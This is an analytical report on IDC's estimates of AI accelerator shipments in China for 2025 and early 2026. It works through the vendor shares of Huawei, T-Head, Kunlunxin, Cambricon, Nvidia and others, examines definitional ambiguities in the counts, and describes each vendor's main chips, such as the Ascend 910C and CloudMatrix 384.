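# Chinese AI chipmakers' 2025 shipments in the April 2026 IDC report

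## What IDC counted, and the terms needed to read it

International Data Corporation (IDC) is an American market research company that estimates how many computers, phones and other devices each manufacturer sells. One of its reports gives the number of AI accelerators that each brand shipped in China in 2025. Accelerators are the processors that do most of the computing when an AI model learns or produces an answer. The report is not public, but reporters at the news agency Reuters reviewed a copy and published figures from it. *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market as Nvidia's lead shrinks* (Pan and Chen, 2026) puts the Chinese market at about 4 million accelerator cards. The American company Nvidia supplied around 2.2 million, and Chinese vendors supplied 1.65 million, or 41% of the total.

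Reuters published the article on 1 April 2026 and later corrected it "to clarify attribution", without saying what it had changed. The correction does not seem to have changed the figures, which are the same in a copy without the correction note, Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market as Nvidia's lead shrinks* (2026). The headline of that copy ends with "IDC says", but the corrected headline does not include those words.

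Most other accounts derive from this one article. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* both credit Reuters, so they don't independently confirm its figures. For IDC's next set of figures, covering the first half of 2026, a reporter at the Chinese newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily also saw IDC data. The resulting article, republished by 东方财富网 as *华为AI芯片中国市场出货量逼近英伟达* (2026), gives the same totals for Nvidia and Huawei as Reuters did. That is some reason to trust Reuters to copy IDC's numbers correctly, but it doesn't show whether IDC estimated them well.

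US and Chinese policy both affected the 2025 result. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China on national security grounds, which kept Nvidia's best products out of the market. According to AP's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), the controls at first stalled sales of one such product, the H200, and by the time President Trump agreed to allow them, Beijing had switched to encouraging Chinese-designed chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told AP that the company had "about 95% market share" in China before the controls. This is Nvidia's own figure and comes without a definition of the market, so it may not be comparable with IDC's 55%.

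Pan and Chen describe a wave of Chinese state spending on AI infrastructure in 2025, in which local governments built computing centres, many under implicit instructions to "buy Chinese". Companies also need Beijing's approval to import even the Nvidia chips that American rules permit, 劉 (2026) reported in *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強* for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk.

### From die to server

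Training or running a large AI model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and many of those multiplications can happen at the same time. An AI accelerator has thousands of small arithmetic units working in parallel, whereas an ordinary central processor works quickly through a few streams of instructions. Some accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed for drawing images and later adapted; Nvidia's are the best known. Others, including Huawei's Ascend line, are more specialised for AI work.

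IDC separates GPUs from non-GPU accelerators in its Chinese data. In 2022, servers with GPUs brought in 89% of the revenue from accelerated servers, which are servers containing any type of accelerator, according to Li's *IDC*, a short item for the trade site JW Insights. By the first half of 2026, non-GPU accelerators had overtaken GPUs in units, at 1.016 million, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). The label "AI GPUs", which Tom's Hardware gives the 1.65 million Chinese cards, is therefore wrong for a large share of them.

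Chipmaking starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon on which a factory prints many copies of the same circuit. Each copy is called a die once it is cut out. A foundry is a company that makes chips designed by other companies. The two foundries relevant here are TSMC in Taiwan, the world leader, and SMIC, the most advanced in mainland China.

Yield is the share of dies that work. It falls steeply as dies get larger, because a larger area is more likely to contain a defect. In the simplest model, yield equals e^(−A×D), where A is the area of the die and D is the average number of defects per unit of area. With an illustrative 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a die of 400 square millimetres has a yield of about 45%, and one of 665 square millimetres about 26%. Those are the approximate sizes of the main dies in the Ascend 950, Huawei's flagship accelerator for 2026, and the Ascend 910C,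 its most capable chip of 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably reduced the size to improve yield. The term also applies to later stages of production, since a finished device can fail in assembly even when all its dies work.

An accelerator's memory has to deliver data fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) does this with a stack of memory dies placed right beside the logic die, which does the calculating. Thousands of very fine wires connect the two through an interposer, a base layer, usually of silicon, on which both sit. The complete device, including the logic, memory and base, is called a package. HBM is difficult to make, and China produced little of it in 2025.

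Epoch AI points out that "chip" can mean either a die or a package. The ambiguity mattered little when a package held one logic die. But a foundry cannot make a single logic die much larger than about 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more computing power now put several in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell generation joins two large logic dies with eight stacks of HBM, and Nvidia sells the result as one GPU. The Ascend 910C also contains two logic dies.

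A customer who buys a thousand Huawei 910Cs gets a thousand packages containing two thousand logic dies. They fill 125 servers at eight accelerators per server, a common arrangement. "Huawei shipped a thousand chips" could describe that order if "chips" means packages, or an order half that size if it means logic dies.

A card is one accelerator in the form in which it goes into a server. The term comes from circuit boards that slot into a computer, but the trade also uses it for accelerators mounted on flat modules. Reuters reports the IDC totals in cards, but not consistently. Pan and Chen use "cards" for Nvidia and for T-Head, the chip design unit of the e-commerce group Alibaba, but "AI chips" for Huawei. They also call the 41% a share of the "AI accelerator server market", although it is a share of cards, calculated by dividing 1.65 million by about 4 million. Chinese reports on the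 later figures are similarly inconsistent. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) counts Nvidia's 678,000 units with 颗, a measure word for small objects such as individual chips. 东方财富网 gives the same number with 块, a measure word for flat pieces such as boards, and switches to 卡, "card", for the smaller vendors. None of these writers was drawing a technical distinction, so their wording is weak evidence of what IDC counted.

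### What a market tracker measures

IDC's regular market counts, called trackers, estimate how many units of a product each brand shipped in a given market and period, and often what they sold for. For example, Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez (2026) report vendor revenue of $166.3 billion in their announcement of IDC's worldwide server tracker for the second quarter of 2026, and also discuss unit shipments and average selling prices.

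The choice of measure can change the ranking. Li reported that in IDC's 2022 data for China, the server makers Inspur, H3C and Nettrix led by sales, but Kunqian, a much less known company, came second by number of servers. The 2025 figures rank accelerator brands instead of server brands, so Nvidia cards in an Inspur server count towards Nvidia.

In the IDC figures, a domestic vendor is a company based in China that designs the accelerator and puts its name on it. IDC counts such a company's cards as Chinese shipments even if the parts come from abroad. Epoch AI cites a teardown of an Ascend 910C that found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from the South Korean makers Samsung and SK Hynix. The 41% is therefore the share that Chinese companies supplied, and China's own factories could have made much less than that.

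A shipment is a unit that a vendor supplied during the period, even if it was still in a warehouse or in a data centre without power when the period ended. Other counts measure different things. Epoch AI estimates how many Ascend units Huawei produced, and in *Chinese AI chips gain huge traction in market*, Ma (2026) refers to "order shipments" when listing Chinese companies that had passed 10,000 units.

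The 2025 totals belong to a series on accelerated computing in China that IDC updates every half-year. Parts of it have reached the public:

| Period | What IDC reported | Known through |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Accelerated servers worth $6.7 billion | Li |
| First half of 2025 | Accelerated servers worth $16 billion; over 1.9 million units; Nvidia about 62%, Chinese chips about 35% | Ma |
| All of 2025 | About 4 million cards; Nvidia 55%, Chinese vendors 41%, AMD 4% | Pan and Chen |
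| First half of 2026 | Nvidia 678,000 units (34%), Huawei 572,000 (28%) | 凤凰网 |

Caixin Global's *Tech Brief (Oct. 10)* (2025) confirms the $16 billion figure and dates IDC's release to 9 October 2025. In 2023, IDC forecast that the market would reach $16.4 billion in 2027. The market came within a few hundred million dollars of that in the first half of 2025, which is a reason to trust the forecasts in this series less than the counts.

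IDC's two releases, a year apart, agree to within about 3% on Nvidia's shipments for the first half of 2025, so IDC does not seem to have changed its definitions in between. In the earlier release, Nvidia's 62% share of 1.9 million units comes to about 1.18 million. In the later one, Nvidia's shipments fell 44% to 678,000, which implies about 1.21 million for the same six months of 2025.

The first-half figures for 2025 also help show what a "unit" is. Dividing $16 billion by 1.9 million units gives about $8,400 per unit. No server with several AI accelerators costs so little, so the units must be cards, even though the revenue is for whole servers. $8,400 is low even for a card, since it includes a share of the cost of the server around it. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's current B300 at roughly $40,000 and assumes about $20,000 for the better version of the Ascend 950. Those are newer and more expensive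 than most of what China bought in 2025, but the gap still suggests that IDC's market includes many modest, inexpensive accelerators.

In *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy*, the Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES expects Chinese vendors to ship 2.123 million "high-end cloud AI accelerators" in 2026, up 136% from 2025. That implies about 900,000 for 2025, little more than half of IDC's 1.65 million. DIGITIMES's narrower definition, limited to "high-end" chips, probably explains much of the gap. Some of it may also come from differences in how the two firms estimate shipments.

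### What the press accounts do not settle

Nobody has published the list of products behind the brand totals. Pan and Chen name only companies, as does The Decoder. Six months later, 凤凰网 remarked that IDC had not specified which products made up Nvidia's share, or whether they included the B200 and B300. The omission matters because a shipment tracker counts every card as one, regardless of its speed. By Epoch AI's figures, a B300 has 6.75 times the peak speed of an Ascend 950 in the same number format.

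The B200 and B300 belong to the Blackwell generation, which Nvidia cannot legally sell in China. Any that are there came through unofficial channels, and it is unclear whether IDC tries to estimate that trade. According to 东方财富网, Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said in September 2026 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market is hard to count, and that Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia on the data Huawei could gather. IDC's figures for the first half of that year still had Nvidia ahead by about 100,000 units. Xu has an obvious interest in the answer, but Nvidia's cards are hard to count, and this affects every percentage in the series because those cards are part of the total used to calculate each company's share.

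Shipment counts also depend on how they treat chips used in-house. Alibaba installs T-Head's chips in its own cloud data centres, and the search company Baidu does the same with those of its chip unit, Kunlunxin. He Hui, an analyst at the research firm Omdia whom Ma quotes, attributes T-Head's high volume partly to "massive internal demand". Transfers within a group may never appear as sales, and a tracker can include or exclude them. IDC sometimes states which it does. Its forecast of about 25,000 robot hands shipped worldwide in 2026, for example, explicitly excludes hands that makers supply to their own robots. No press account gives the corresponding rule for accelerators. If IDC applied the same exclusion there, T-Head's 265,000 cards would all be outside sales, and its real output would be larger.

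It is also unclear from the accounts whether IDC counts a device with two logic dies as one unit or two. This could affect Huawei's total of 812,000 the most. If every unit were a 910C, which has two dies, and IDC had counted dies, Huawei would have shipped only 406,000 accelerators. But "cards" more naturally refers to packages than to dies, and that reading better fits Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend units in 2025.

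## The vendor figures and the arithmetic behind them

Pan and Chen give card counts for the four largest Chinese vendors but only percentages for the next three, so comparing all seven takes some calculation. In this table, figures in italics are calculations and the rest are IDC's, as Reuters reported them.

| Vendor | Cards shipped in China, 2025 | Share of domestic supply | Share of whole market |
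|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 812,000 | *49.2%* | *20.2%* |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | *16.1%* | *6.6%* |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | *7.0%* | *2.9%* |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | *7.0%* | *2.9%* |
| Hygon | *82,500* | 5% | *2.1%* |
| MetaX | *66,000* | 4% | *1.6%* |
| Iluvatar CoreX | *49,500* | 3% | *1.2%* |
| Chinese vendors not named | *143,000* | *8.7%* | *3.6%* |
| **All Chinese vendors** | 1,650,000 | 100% | 41% |
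| Nvidia | 2,200,000 | | 55% |
| AMD | 160,000 | | 4% |

Unlike T-Head and Kunlunxin, the Chinese chip designers Cambricon, Hygon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX don't belong to an internet company. AMD is Nvidia's main American competitor in GPUs.

Huawei's share of domestic supply is 812,000 ÷ 1,650,000, or 49%, in line with the "roughly half" in the Reuters text. Huawei shipped about three times as many cards as T-Head. The four largest vendors together shipped 812,000 + 265,000 + 116,000 + 116,000 = 1,309,000 cards, or 79% of the domestic total.

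The divisor for shares of the whole market is the sum of the three groups: 2.2 million + 160,000 + 1.65 million = 4.01 million, which Reuters gives as approximately 4 million. Most of the uncertainty in that sum comes from Nvidia's figure. If its 2.2 million is rounded to the nearest 100,000, the market could be between 3.96 and 4.06 million cards, and Huawei's share between 20.0% and 20.5%. The first decimal place in the last column is therefore approximate.

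The percentages for Hygon, MetaX and Iluvatar are shares of the 1.65 million cards that Chinese vendors shipped, not of the 4 million in the whole market. Together they come to 12%, or 198,000 cards. Applying them to the whole market would give about 480,000, more than the 341,000 cards left for all the smaller Chinese vendors after the four largest are subtracted.

### Cards from vendors that Reuters did not name

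Subtracting the seven named vendors from the domestic total leaves 143,000 cards (1,650,000 − 1,309,000 − 198,000). This is the least certain number in the table because it is a small difference between large rounded numbers.

The reported shares of 5%, 4% and 3% could each be off by up to half a percentage point because of rounding, so the three vendors' combined share could be anywhere from 10.5% to 13.5%, or 173,000 to 223,000 cards. That alone widens the remainder to between 118,000 and 168,000. The domestic total is also rounded, probably to the nearest 10,000, and the four largest vendors' counts to the nearest 1,000. If all the rounding errors pushed the remainder in the same direction, it could be as small as 112,000 or as large as 174,000.

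Several companies probably shipped these 143,000 cards. Reuters seems to have listed vendors in order of size, so each unnamed vendor should have shipped fewer than Iluvatar's roughly 50,000, which would mean there are at least three. IDC tracks 11 Chinese vendors in its report on the first half of 2026. If IDC tracked the same 11 in 2025, Reuters left out four, which shipped an average of about 36,000 cards each.

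One of the four is probably Moore Threads, a GPU company. 东方财富网 places it sixth among Chinese vendors in the first half of 2026, with 50,000 to 100,000 cards. If Moore Threads shipped fewer cards than Iluvatar in 2025, it shipped about as many in those six months as in all of 2025, or more.

### "Nearly half" and 256,000

Reuters and Khaleej Times both wrote "nearly half" in their headlines, but their articles put Chinese vendors' share of the market at 41%, the figure The Decoder used in its headline. Half of the market would have been about 2 million cards, some 355,000 more than Chinese vendors shipped, and that difference is larger than T-Head's entire output. Huawei accounted for nearly half of the Chinese vendors' shipments, which is easy to confuse with their share of the whole market.

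Tom's Hardware gives T-Head 256,000 cards, but the Reuters text, Khaleej Times and The Decoder all give 265,000, so someone almost certainly swapped two digits. The lower figure reduces T-Head's share of domestic supply from 16.1% to 15.5%. Adding up the table would not expose the mistake, because the 9,000-card difference could belong to the unnamed vendors. Tom's Hardware also puts Huawei at "nearly 20%" of the market, but Huawei's 812,000 cards are slightly more than 20%.

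### The first half of 2026

IDC's next figures put the market at 2.008 million accelerators for January to June 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000 of them and Huawei shipped 572,000, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). The other reported shares are 7% for T-Head, 5% for Cambricon, 4% for Kunlunxin and 3% for Hygon. Nine of the 11 Chinese vendors increased their shipments from a year earlier.

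These percentages are shares of the whole market, whereas the 2025 percentages for the smaller vendors are shares of domestic supply. Hygon's 5% of domestic supply in 2025 was about 2% of the whole market, so its 3% here is an increase.

东方财富网 adds that T-Head shipped 133,000 cards, and that Cambricon, Kunlunxin, Hygon and Moore Threads, in that order, each shipped between 50,000 and 100,000. Combining those limits with the rounded shares narrows the ranges. Cambricon's 5% share, for example, means 90,000 to 110,000 cards, which the upper limit reduces to between 90,000 and 100,000.

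"Nearly half" was out of date by then because the Chinese share had risen above half. Without Nvidia's cards, the total was 1.33 million for AMD and the Chinese vendors combined. For the Chinese share to have stayed below half, AMD would have had to ship more than 326,000 cards in six months, about twice its total for all of 2025.

Some coverage of these figures contains errors. The summary at the top of *大厂醒悟了，卷模型不如卖芯片* (2026), from the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, states that Kunlunxin and T-Head together supply more of the market than Nvidia. Their combined share is 11%, against Nvidia's 34%. The claim is true only if Huawei is included, which brings the total to 39%. *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), from the investment newsletter AdValorem, attributes a "9% drop in GPU volume" to the absence of Nvidia's B200 and B300 from the half-year data. However, the 9% is IDC's forecast for the whole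 of 2026, while the fall in the first half was 26%. IDC also didn't say whether it had left those products out, as 凤凰网 noted.

### Splitting 2025 into halves

Subtracting the first-half figure in IDC's half-yearly releases from the annual total that Reuters reported in April gives an estimate for the second half of 2025. Calculated figures are again in italics.

| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | Average half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
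|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole market | over 1.9 million | *2.1 million* | *2.0 million* | 2.008 million |
| Nvidia | *1.21 million* | *0.99 million* | *1.1 million* | 678,000 |
| All Chinese vendors | *665,000* | *985,000* | *825,000* | *up to 1.33 million* |
| Huawei | over 300,000 | *about 500,000* | *406,000* | 572,000 |
| T-Head | | | *132,500* | 133,000 |
| Cambricon | | | *58,000* | *90,000–100,000* |
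| Kunlunxin | | | *58,000* | *70,000–90,000* |
| Hygon | | | *41,000* | *50,000–70,000* |

Ma reported from IDC's October 2025 release that Chinese vendors had 35% of a market of 1.9 million cards in the first half of the year, or about 665,000 cards. Subtracting that from their full-year total leaves about 985,000 for the second half, or 47% of that half's market. Nvidia's second-half shipments come to roughly the same number, so the two sides were already about level by the end of 2025. "Nearly half" would fairly describe the Chinese vendors' share in those six months, but nothing in the article suggests that the headline refers to that period.

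The estimate of Huawei's second-half shipments depends on what "over 300,000" means for the first half. 东方财富网 writes 30多万, which can mean anything from 300,000 to just under 400,000, so second-half shipments could be anywhere between about 412,000 and 512,000. Two secondhand accounts suggest a figure near the top of that range. Radar Digital puts Huawei's first-half 2025 shipments at "just over" 300,000, and AdValorem gives the growth over the year as 86%, which implies about 308,000. AdValorem's number would put second-half shipments at about 504,000 cards, though its other mistakes make it a weak source.

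If so, most of Huawei's growth came earlier than the annual comparison suggests. Its half-yearly shipments rose by 264,000 between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and about three quarters of that rise came by the end of 2025. Shipments grew by only about 13% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026.

T-Head did not grow even that much. It shipped 265,000 cards in 2025, an average of 132,500 per half, and 133,000 in the first half of 2026. Nobody has published its two halves of 2025 separately, but with that average, T-Head can't have clearly beaten both. Either it shipped less than in the second half of 2025, or it was one of the two vendors whose shipments fell from a year earlier. If its 2025 shipments followed the general pattern for Chinese vendors, it shipped about 107,000 cards in the first half and 158,000 in the second, and its shipments then fell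 by around 16% in the first half of 2026. Its market share was 6.6% in both 2025 and the first half of 2026.

Cambricon and Kunlunxin tied at 116,000 cards each in 2025. Six months later Cambricon was ahead, with shipments 56% to 72% above its 2025 half-year average, compared with 21% to 56% for Kunlunxin. Because the shares are rounded, the gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to 30,000 cards, but the ranking in 东方财富网 comes from a reporter who saw the data.

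Companies outside the top group grew faster than most of the better-known vendors. AMD and the Chinese vendors below the four largest together shipped 501,000 cards in all of 2025 and about 440,000 in the first half of 2026. The published figures don't show how many of those cards were AMD's.

These comparisons assume that IDC has not changed its 2025 estimates since April. Market researchers do revise past figures, and any revision distorts a result obtained by subtraction. Suppose IDC had since added 30,000 cards to its estimate for Huawei's first half. Subtracting the revised first-half figure from the old annual total would understate the second half by 30,000 cards, or about 6%.

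According to 劉, GPU shipments fell 26% to 991,000 in the first half of 2026, while shipments of other accelerators rose almost 80% to 1.016 million. These figures imply shipments of about 1.34 million GPUs and 565,000 other accelerators in the first half of 2025, or 1.9 million in total. That closely matches the October 2025 release, so IDC does not seem to have revised the market total for that half by much. Individual vendors' figures could still have changed within that total, and no comparable figures exist for the second half of 2025.

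By the same calculation, Nvidia's GPU shipments fell by about 530,000 cards over the year, while total GPU shipments fell by only about 350,000. Other companies' GPU shipments therefore rose from roughly 130,000 to 313,000.

IDC expects shipments to be much larger in the second half of 2026 than in the first. It forecasts 19% growth for the full year, which would raise the total from 4.01 million accelerators in 2025 to about 4.77 million, with 2.76 million of them shipping after June. It expects GPU shipments to fall 9%. Nvidia and AMD alone shipped 2.36 million cards in 2025, presumably nearly all GPUs, so a 9% fall would still leave at least 2.15 million GPUs for 2026. Vendors shipped 991,000 GPUs in the first half, so IDC must expect GPU shipments to recover. Extending the 26% drop to the whole year would contradict its forecast.

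### Whether four vendors hold 95% of non-GPU shipments

Several accounts of the October Reuters story also repeat a claim that Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon hold 95% of China's non-GPU accelerators. The claim is inconsistent with the vendor shares published alongside it.

Non-GPU accelerators made up 1.016 million of the 2.008 million shipped, or 51% of the market, and 95% of that is 48% of the market. The four vendors' reported shares of 28%, 7%, 4% and 5% add up to 44%. Rounding cannot explain the gap, because the sum would be only 46% even if each share were half a point higher than reported.

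The four vendors shipped between 866,000 and 895,000 cards, which is 85% to 88% of the non-GPU total if every card was a non-GPU accelerator. The share would be lower if IDC classed any of their products as GPUs. A 95% share would require about 965,000 cards, roughly 80,000 more than the vendor shares imply.

The accounts differ on what the 95% measures. 劉 attributes the claim to IDC and describes it as a share of the non-GPU market. Radar Digital and 虎嗅网 describe it as a share of shipments, and 虎嗅网 adds "about". TechNode leaves the claim out. Nobody reports that IDC was measuring revenue, though "market" could refer to it. The four companies' share of revenue could well be higher than their share of units if they sell more expensive cards than their smaller competitors.

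Alternatively, the claim may have originally covered a fifth company. Including Hygon raises the share to between 90% and 95%, so it could barely reach 95% if IDC counted Hygon's accelerators as non-GPU and all the rounding was favorable. Or the 95% could describe a different period. It fits 2025 fairly well, because the four companies shipped 1.309 million cards that year, which would be 95% of a non-GPU total of 1.378 million. The unnamed vendors could easily have shipped the other 69,000.

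For the first half of 2026, the safer figure is "about 87% of non-GPU units", with a note that it was calculated from rounded shares. By either figure, the four companies supplied most of the non-GPU accelerators shipped in China.

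## Which chips each vendor was shipping

Press accounts of the IDC report name vendors but not models, so readers have to infer which products made up the 1.65 million cards. The evidence comes from papers by the vendors' engineers, software manuals, laboratory analyses of the chips and analysts' estimates. It points to a main product for each of the four largest vendors, though the evidence for Cambricon is weaker. Analysts have also estimated how Huawei's total divides between models.

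### Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C

Huawei's main accelerators in 2025 were two versions of the Ascend 910, which use the same logic die. The 910B has one of these dies and the 910C has two. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, uses these counts when it estimates that 2.9 million dies were enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs (800,000 + 2 × 1,050,000 = 2.9 million).

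*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), by engineers from Huawei and the AI company SiliconFlow, describes the larger chip in detail. They call it the "Ascend 910", but its two dies and the system they installed it in identify it as the 910C. Each die has 24 cores for multiplying tables of numbers and 48 for simpler operations on individual numbers. The two dies share eight stacks of memory and exchange data over a fast connection inside the package.

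*SMC-AI* (2026), a paper on simulating trillions of atoms, lists the 910C package with 128 GB of memory and 3.2 terabytes per second (TB/s) of memory bandwidth, half of it for each die. The 910B cards that researchers used for *KunPeng* (2025), an AI model of the ocean, had 64 GB each, so on paper a 910C is roughly two 910Bs in one package.

This design gave Huawei a more powerful accelerator without a new or larger die, which would have had a lower yield. But software still has to divide its work between the two dies. When Zuo and colleagues ran the language model DeepSeek-R1, they spread its specialised sub-networks, called experts, over as many as 320 dies in 160 packages, with one expert per die.

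In September 2025, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), also from SemiAnalysis, projected that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascend units that year, including 653,000 910Cs. The other 152,000 were presumably 910Bs. If IDC's 812,000 cards had the same mix, they included about 659,000 910Cs and 153,000 910Bs, which together contained 1.47 million logic dies.

That split is a projection made with almost four months of the year left, and another passage in the same article suggests a different split. Patel and colleagues expected the foundry SMIC to make enough dies for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, though a shortage of HBM would leave some of them unfinished. At that roughly two-to-one ratio, IDC's total would include about 541,000 910Cs. The 910C was probably the majority under either split, but "about 80%" is less certain than the exact projection suggests.

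Two dies and 128 GB of memory make either one 910C or two 910Bs, so moving production to the 910C lowers Huawei's card count without reducing the computing power shipped. By SemiAnalysis's figures, Huawei shipped 507,000 units in 2024, most of them 910Bs, so units grew by 59% in 2025. If more than half of the 2024 units had a single die, they contained fewer than 761,000 dies, compared with 1.46 million in the 2025 projection. The number of dies therefore grew by at least 92%.

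Huawei's 2026 successors, the Ascend 950PR and 950DT, don't belong in the 2025 count. Epoch AI places mass production of the 950PR in the first quarter of 2026 and expects the 950DT in the fourth.

### CloudMatrix 384

A large language model needs more memory than one accelerator has, so operators spread it over many accelerators, which must constantly exchange intermediate results. In most data centres, these exchanges are fast between accelerators in the same server and much slower between servers. Huawei designed CloudMatrix 384 to remove most of that difference. It joins 384 of the company's 910C accelerators into what Huawei calls a supernode, a group of servers that software can treat as one large machine.

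According to Zuo and colleagues, each server holds eight 910Cs and four of Huawei's Kunpeng central processors. Forty-eight servers fill 12 racks, and another four racks hold only network switches. Each server also has seven switch chips of its own, each connected to a different 16 of the 112 switch chips in those four racks. Because these central switches can carry all the traffic that the servers send at full speed, an accelerator can reach one in another rack almost as quickly as it can reach a neighbour. The engineers measured a bandwidth loss of less than 3% between servers and an added delay of under a millionth of a second.

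CloudMatrix's drawback is the amount of equipment and electricity it needs. In their April 2025 article, Patel and colleagues counted 6,912 optical transceivers, or 18 per accelerator. These devices convert electrical signals into light and back. In the article's comparison with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which joins 72 Blackwell GPUs, CloudMatrix has almost twice the computing power and 3.6 times the memory, but draws 4.1 times as much electricity. Patel and colleagues consider this a reasonable trade-off for China, which has plenty of electricity but few advanced chips.

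Huawei's engineers tested the system by running DeepSeek-R1 on it, and each 910C generated 1,943 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. DeepSeek reported an average of 1,850 per GPU from its own service, which runs on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for China. The results are not directly comparable, since Huawei chose its test conditions and DeepSeek's average comes from a service with real users. But they suggest that the 910C can do useful work on a large model when specialists tune the software for it.

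If IDC counts packages, a full CloudMatrix adds 384 to Huawei's total. A thousand of these systems would have used 384,000 910Cs, or 59% of the number SemiAnalysis projected, but a total in cards doesn't show how many systems Huawei built. There are also smaller configurations, such as the servers used in *SMC-AI*, which had four accelerators each.

### T-Head's Zhenwu 810E

T-Head launched its Zhenwu 810E on 29 January 2026, but the chip may be among the 265,000 T-Head cards IDC counted for 2025, because Alibaba had been using it for some time before the launch. TechNode reported at the launch that Alibaba's cloud business already had it in clusters of 10,000 cards. According to Caixin Global's *Alibaba Unveils New AI Chip to Rival Nvidia's China Offerings* (2026), T-Head identified the chip on its website as the "PPU" that the state broadcaster CCTV had shown in September 2025.

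Alibaba's software records suggest an even earlier start. Alibaba Cloud's *SDK release note* covers the development kit, the tools programmers need to use the chip. Two updates added support for February 2025 versions of vLLM and SGLang, programs for running language models. The notes are undated, but a cloud provider would have little reason to add those versions long after newer ones had replaced them. So customers or Alibaba's own engineers were probably running large models on the chip by spring 2025.

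The 810E probably made up most of T-Head's total, but perhaps not all. The release notes also mention "610 cards", apparently another model in the same family, but don't describe them. T-Head has an older chip, the Hanguang 800, for inference (running a trained model, as opposed to training one). The 265,000 could include any Hanguang cards still shipping in 2025.

The 810E has 96 GB of HBM2e, an older generation of high-bandwidth memory, and can exchange data with other accelerators at 700 gigabytes per second (GB/s). It does so over ICN, a connection T-Head designed itself, according to TrendForce (2026), a Taiwanese market research firm. Servers hold 8 or 16 of the cards.

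Most accounts compare the 810E with two Nvidia chips made to comply with American export rules, the A800 and the H20. TrendForce reported in an earlier comparison of Chinese accelerators that the A800 has 80 GB of memory and the H20 has 96 GB of the newer HBM3. The A800's link runs at 400 GB/s, and the H20's is somewhat faster than the 810E's, according to an AI-generated summary published with Caixin Global's *Alibaba's New Processor Shows Applications Are Key to AI Chip Success* (2026). The Chinese electronics site EEFocus ranks Huawei's 910B below the 810E for both the amount and the type of memory.

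These comparisons cover how much data the chip can hold and move, not how fast it calculates. TechNode, citing unnamed industry insiders, reports performance "comparable to NVIDIA's H20", with some upgraded versions ahead of Nvidia's A100. That report is weak support for any estimate of T-Head's total computing power.

Accounts also differ on the chip's purpose. Caixin Global's second article describes a PPU as a circuit for language-model inference, whereas T-Head's website lists both training and inference. The release notes support T-Head's description. They include fixes for two memory faults, one in training large models and one in training an image model. Alibaba would hardly have needed these fixes if the chip only ran trained models.

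According to TMTPost's *Alibaba's T-Head Unveils Zhenwu M890 AI Chip for Agentic Workloads* (2026), T-Head unveiled the 810E's successor, the Zhenwu M890, on 20 May 2026. The article describes the chip as three times as fast as the 810E, with 144 GB of memory.

### Kunlunxin's P800 and Cambricon's Siyuan 590

Kunlunxin's main product in 2025 was the P800, the third generation of Baidu's Kunlun accelerators. Baidu used more than 5,000 of them to train a family of models that read text and images, according to the models' technical report, *Qianfan-VL* (2025). The cryptocurrency news site Coinlive, relaying the Chinese newswire Jin10, quotes a Baidu executive as announcing several 10,000-card P800 clusters since 2025. These accounts confirm that the P800 was in volume production, but they cover only part of the 116,000 cards that IDC counted.

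TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to study them, puts the P800's speed at 345 teraflops, or 345 trillion calculations per second, on 16-bit numbers. Its *Baidu Kunlunxin P800 AI Accelerator Processor Floorplan Analysis* (2026) describes that as comparable to Nvidia's A100 and Huawei's 910B. The analysis refers to "the" die inside the package, so the P800 probably has one logic die.

TechInsights' *Baidu Kunlunxin P800 AI Accelerator Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2026) found two versions of the P800 package that fit the same socket, one from a Chinese manufacturer and one from Samsung. Both use a silicon interposer, so the P800 probably has HBM.

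The amount of that memory is harder to establish. HAMi is a program that lets several users share an accelerator. *启用昆仑芯 VXPU*, part of its manual, includes an example that assigns 24,576 megabytes of a P800 to one task. If the example is realistic, the card has at least 24 GB, but the total could be several times that. The manual lists the device as "P800-OAM". OAM is a standard format for flat accelerator modules.

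The P800 has separate units for multiplying numbers and sending data to other chips, two jobs that compete for the same circuits on an ordinary GPU. This lets it send one block of results while it calculates the next. Baidu's paper *Qianfan-VL* reports that this overlap cut the time for large operations by 40%.

Kunlunxin may also have sold some older cards in 2025. The second-generation Kunlun 2 runs at 128 teraflops, 37% of the P800's speed, so the combined computing power of the 116,000 cards would be noticeably lower if many of them were Kunlun 2s. First-generation cards are unlikely to have mattered much. TechInsights' *Baidu Kunlun1-T AI Processor with Samsung I-Cube 2.5D Package Technology* lists 16 GB of memory for that generation. A model with 8 billion parameters, small by 2025 standards, takes up all 16 GB at two bytes per parameter and leaves no room for the user's text.

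Kunlunxin planned to follow the P800 in 2026 with the M100, a chip for large-scale inference, according to TrendForce.

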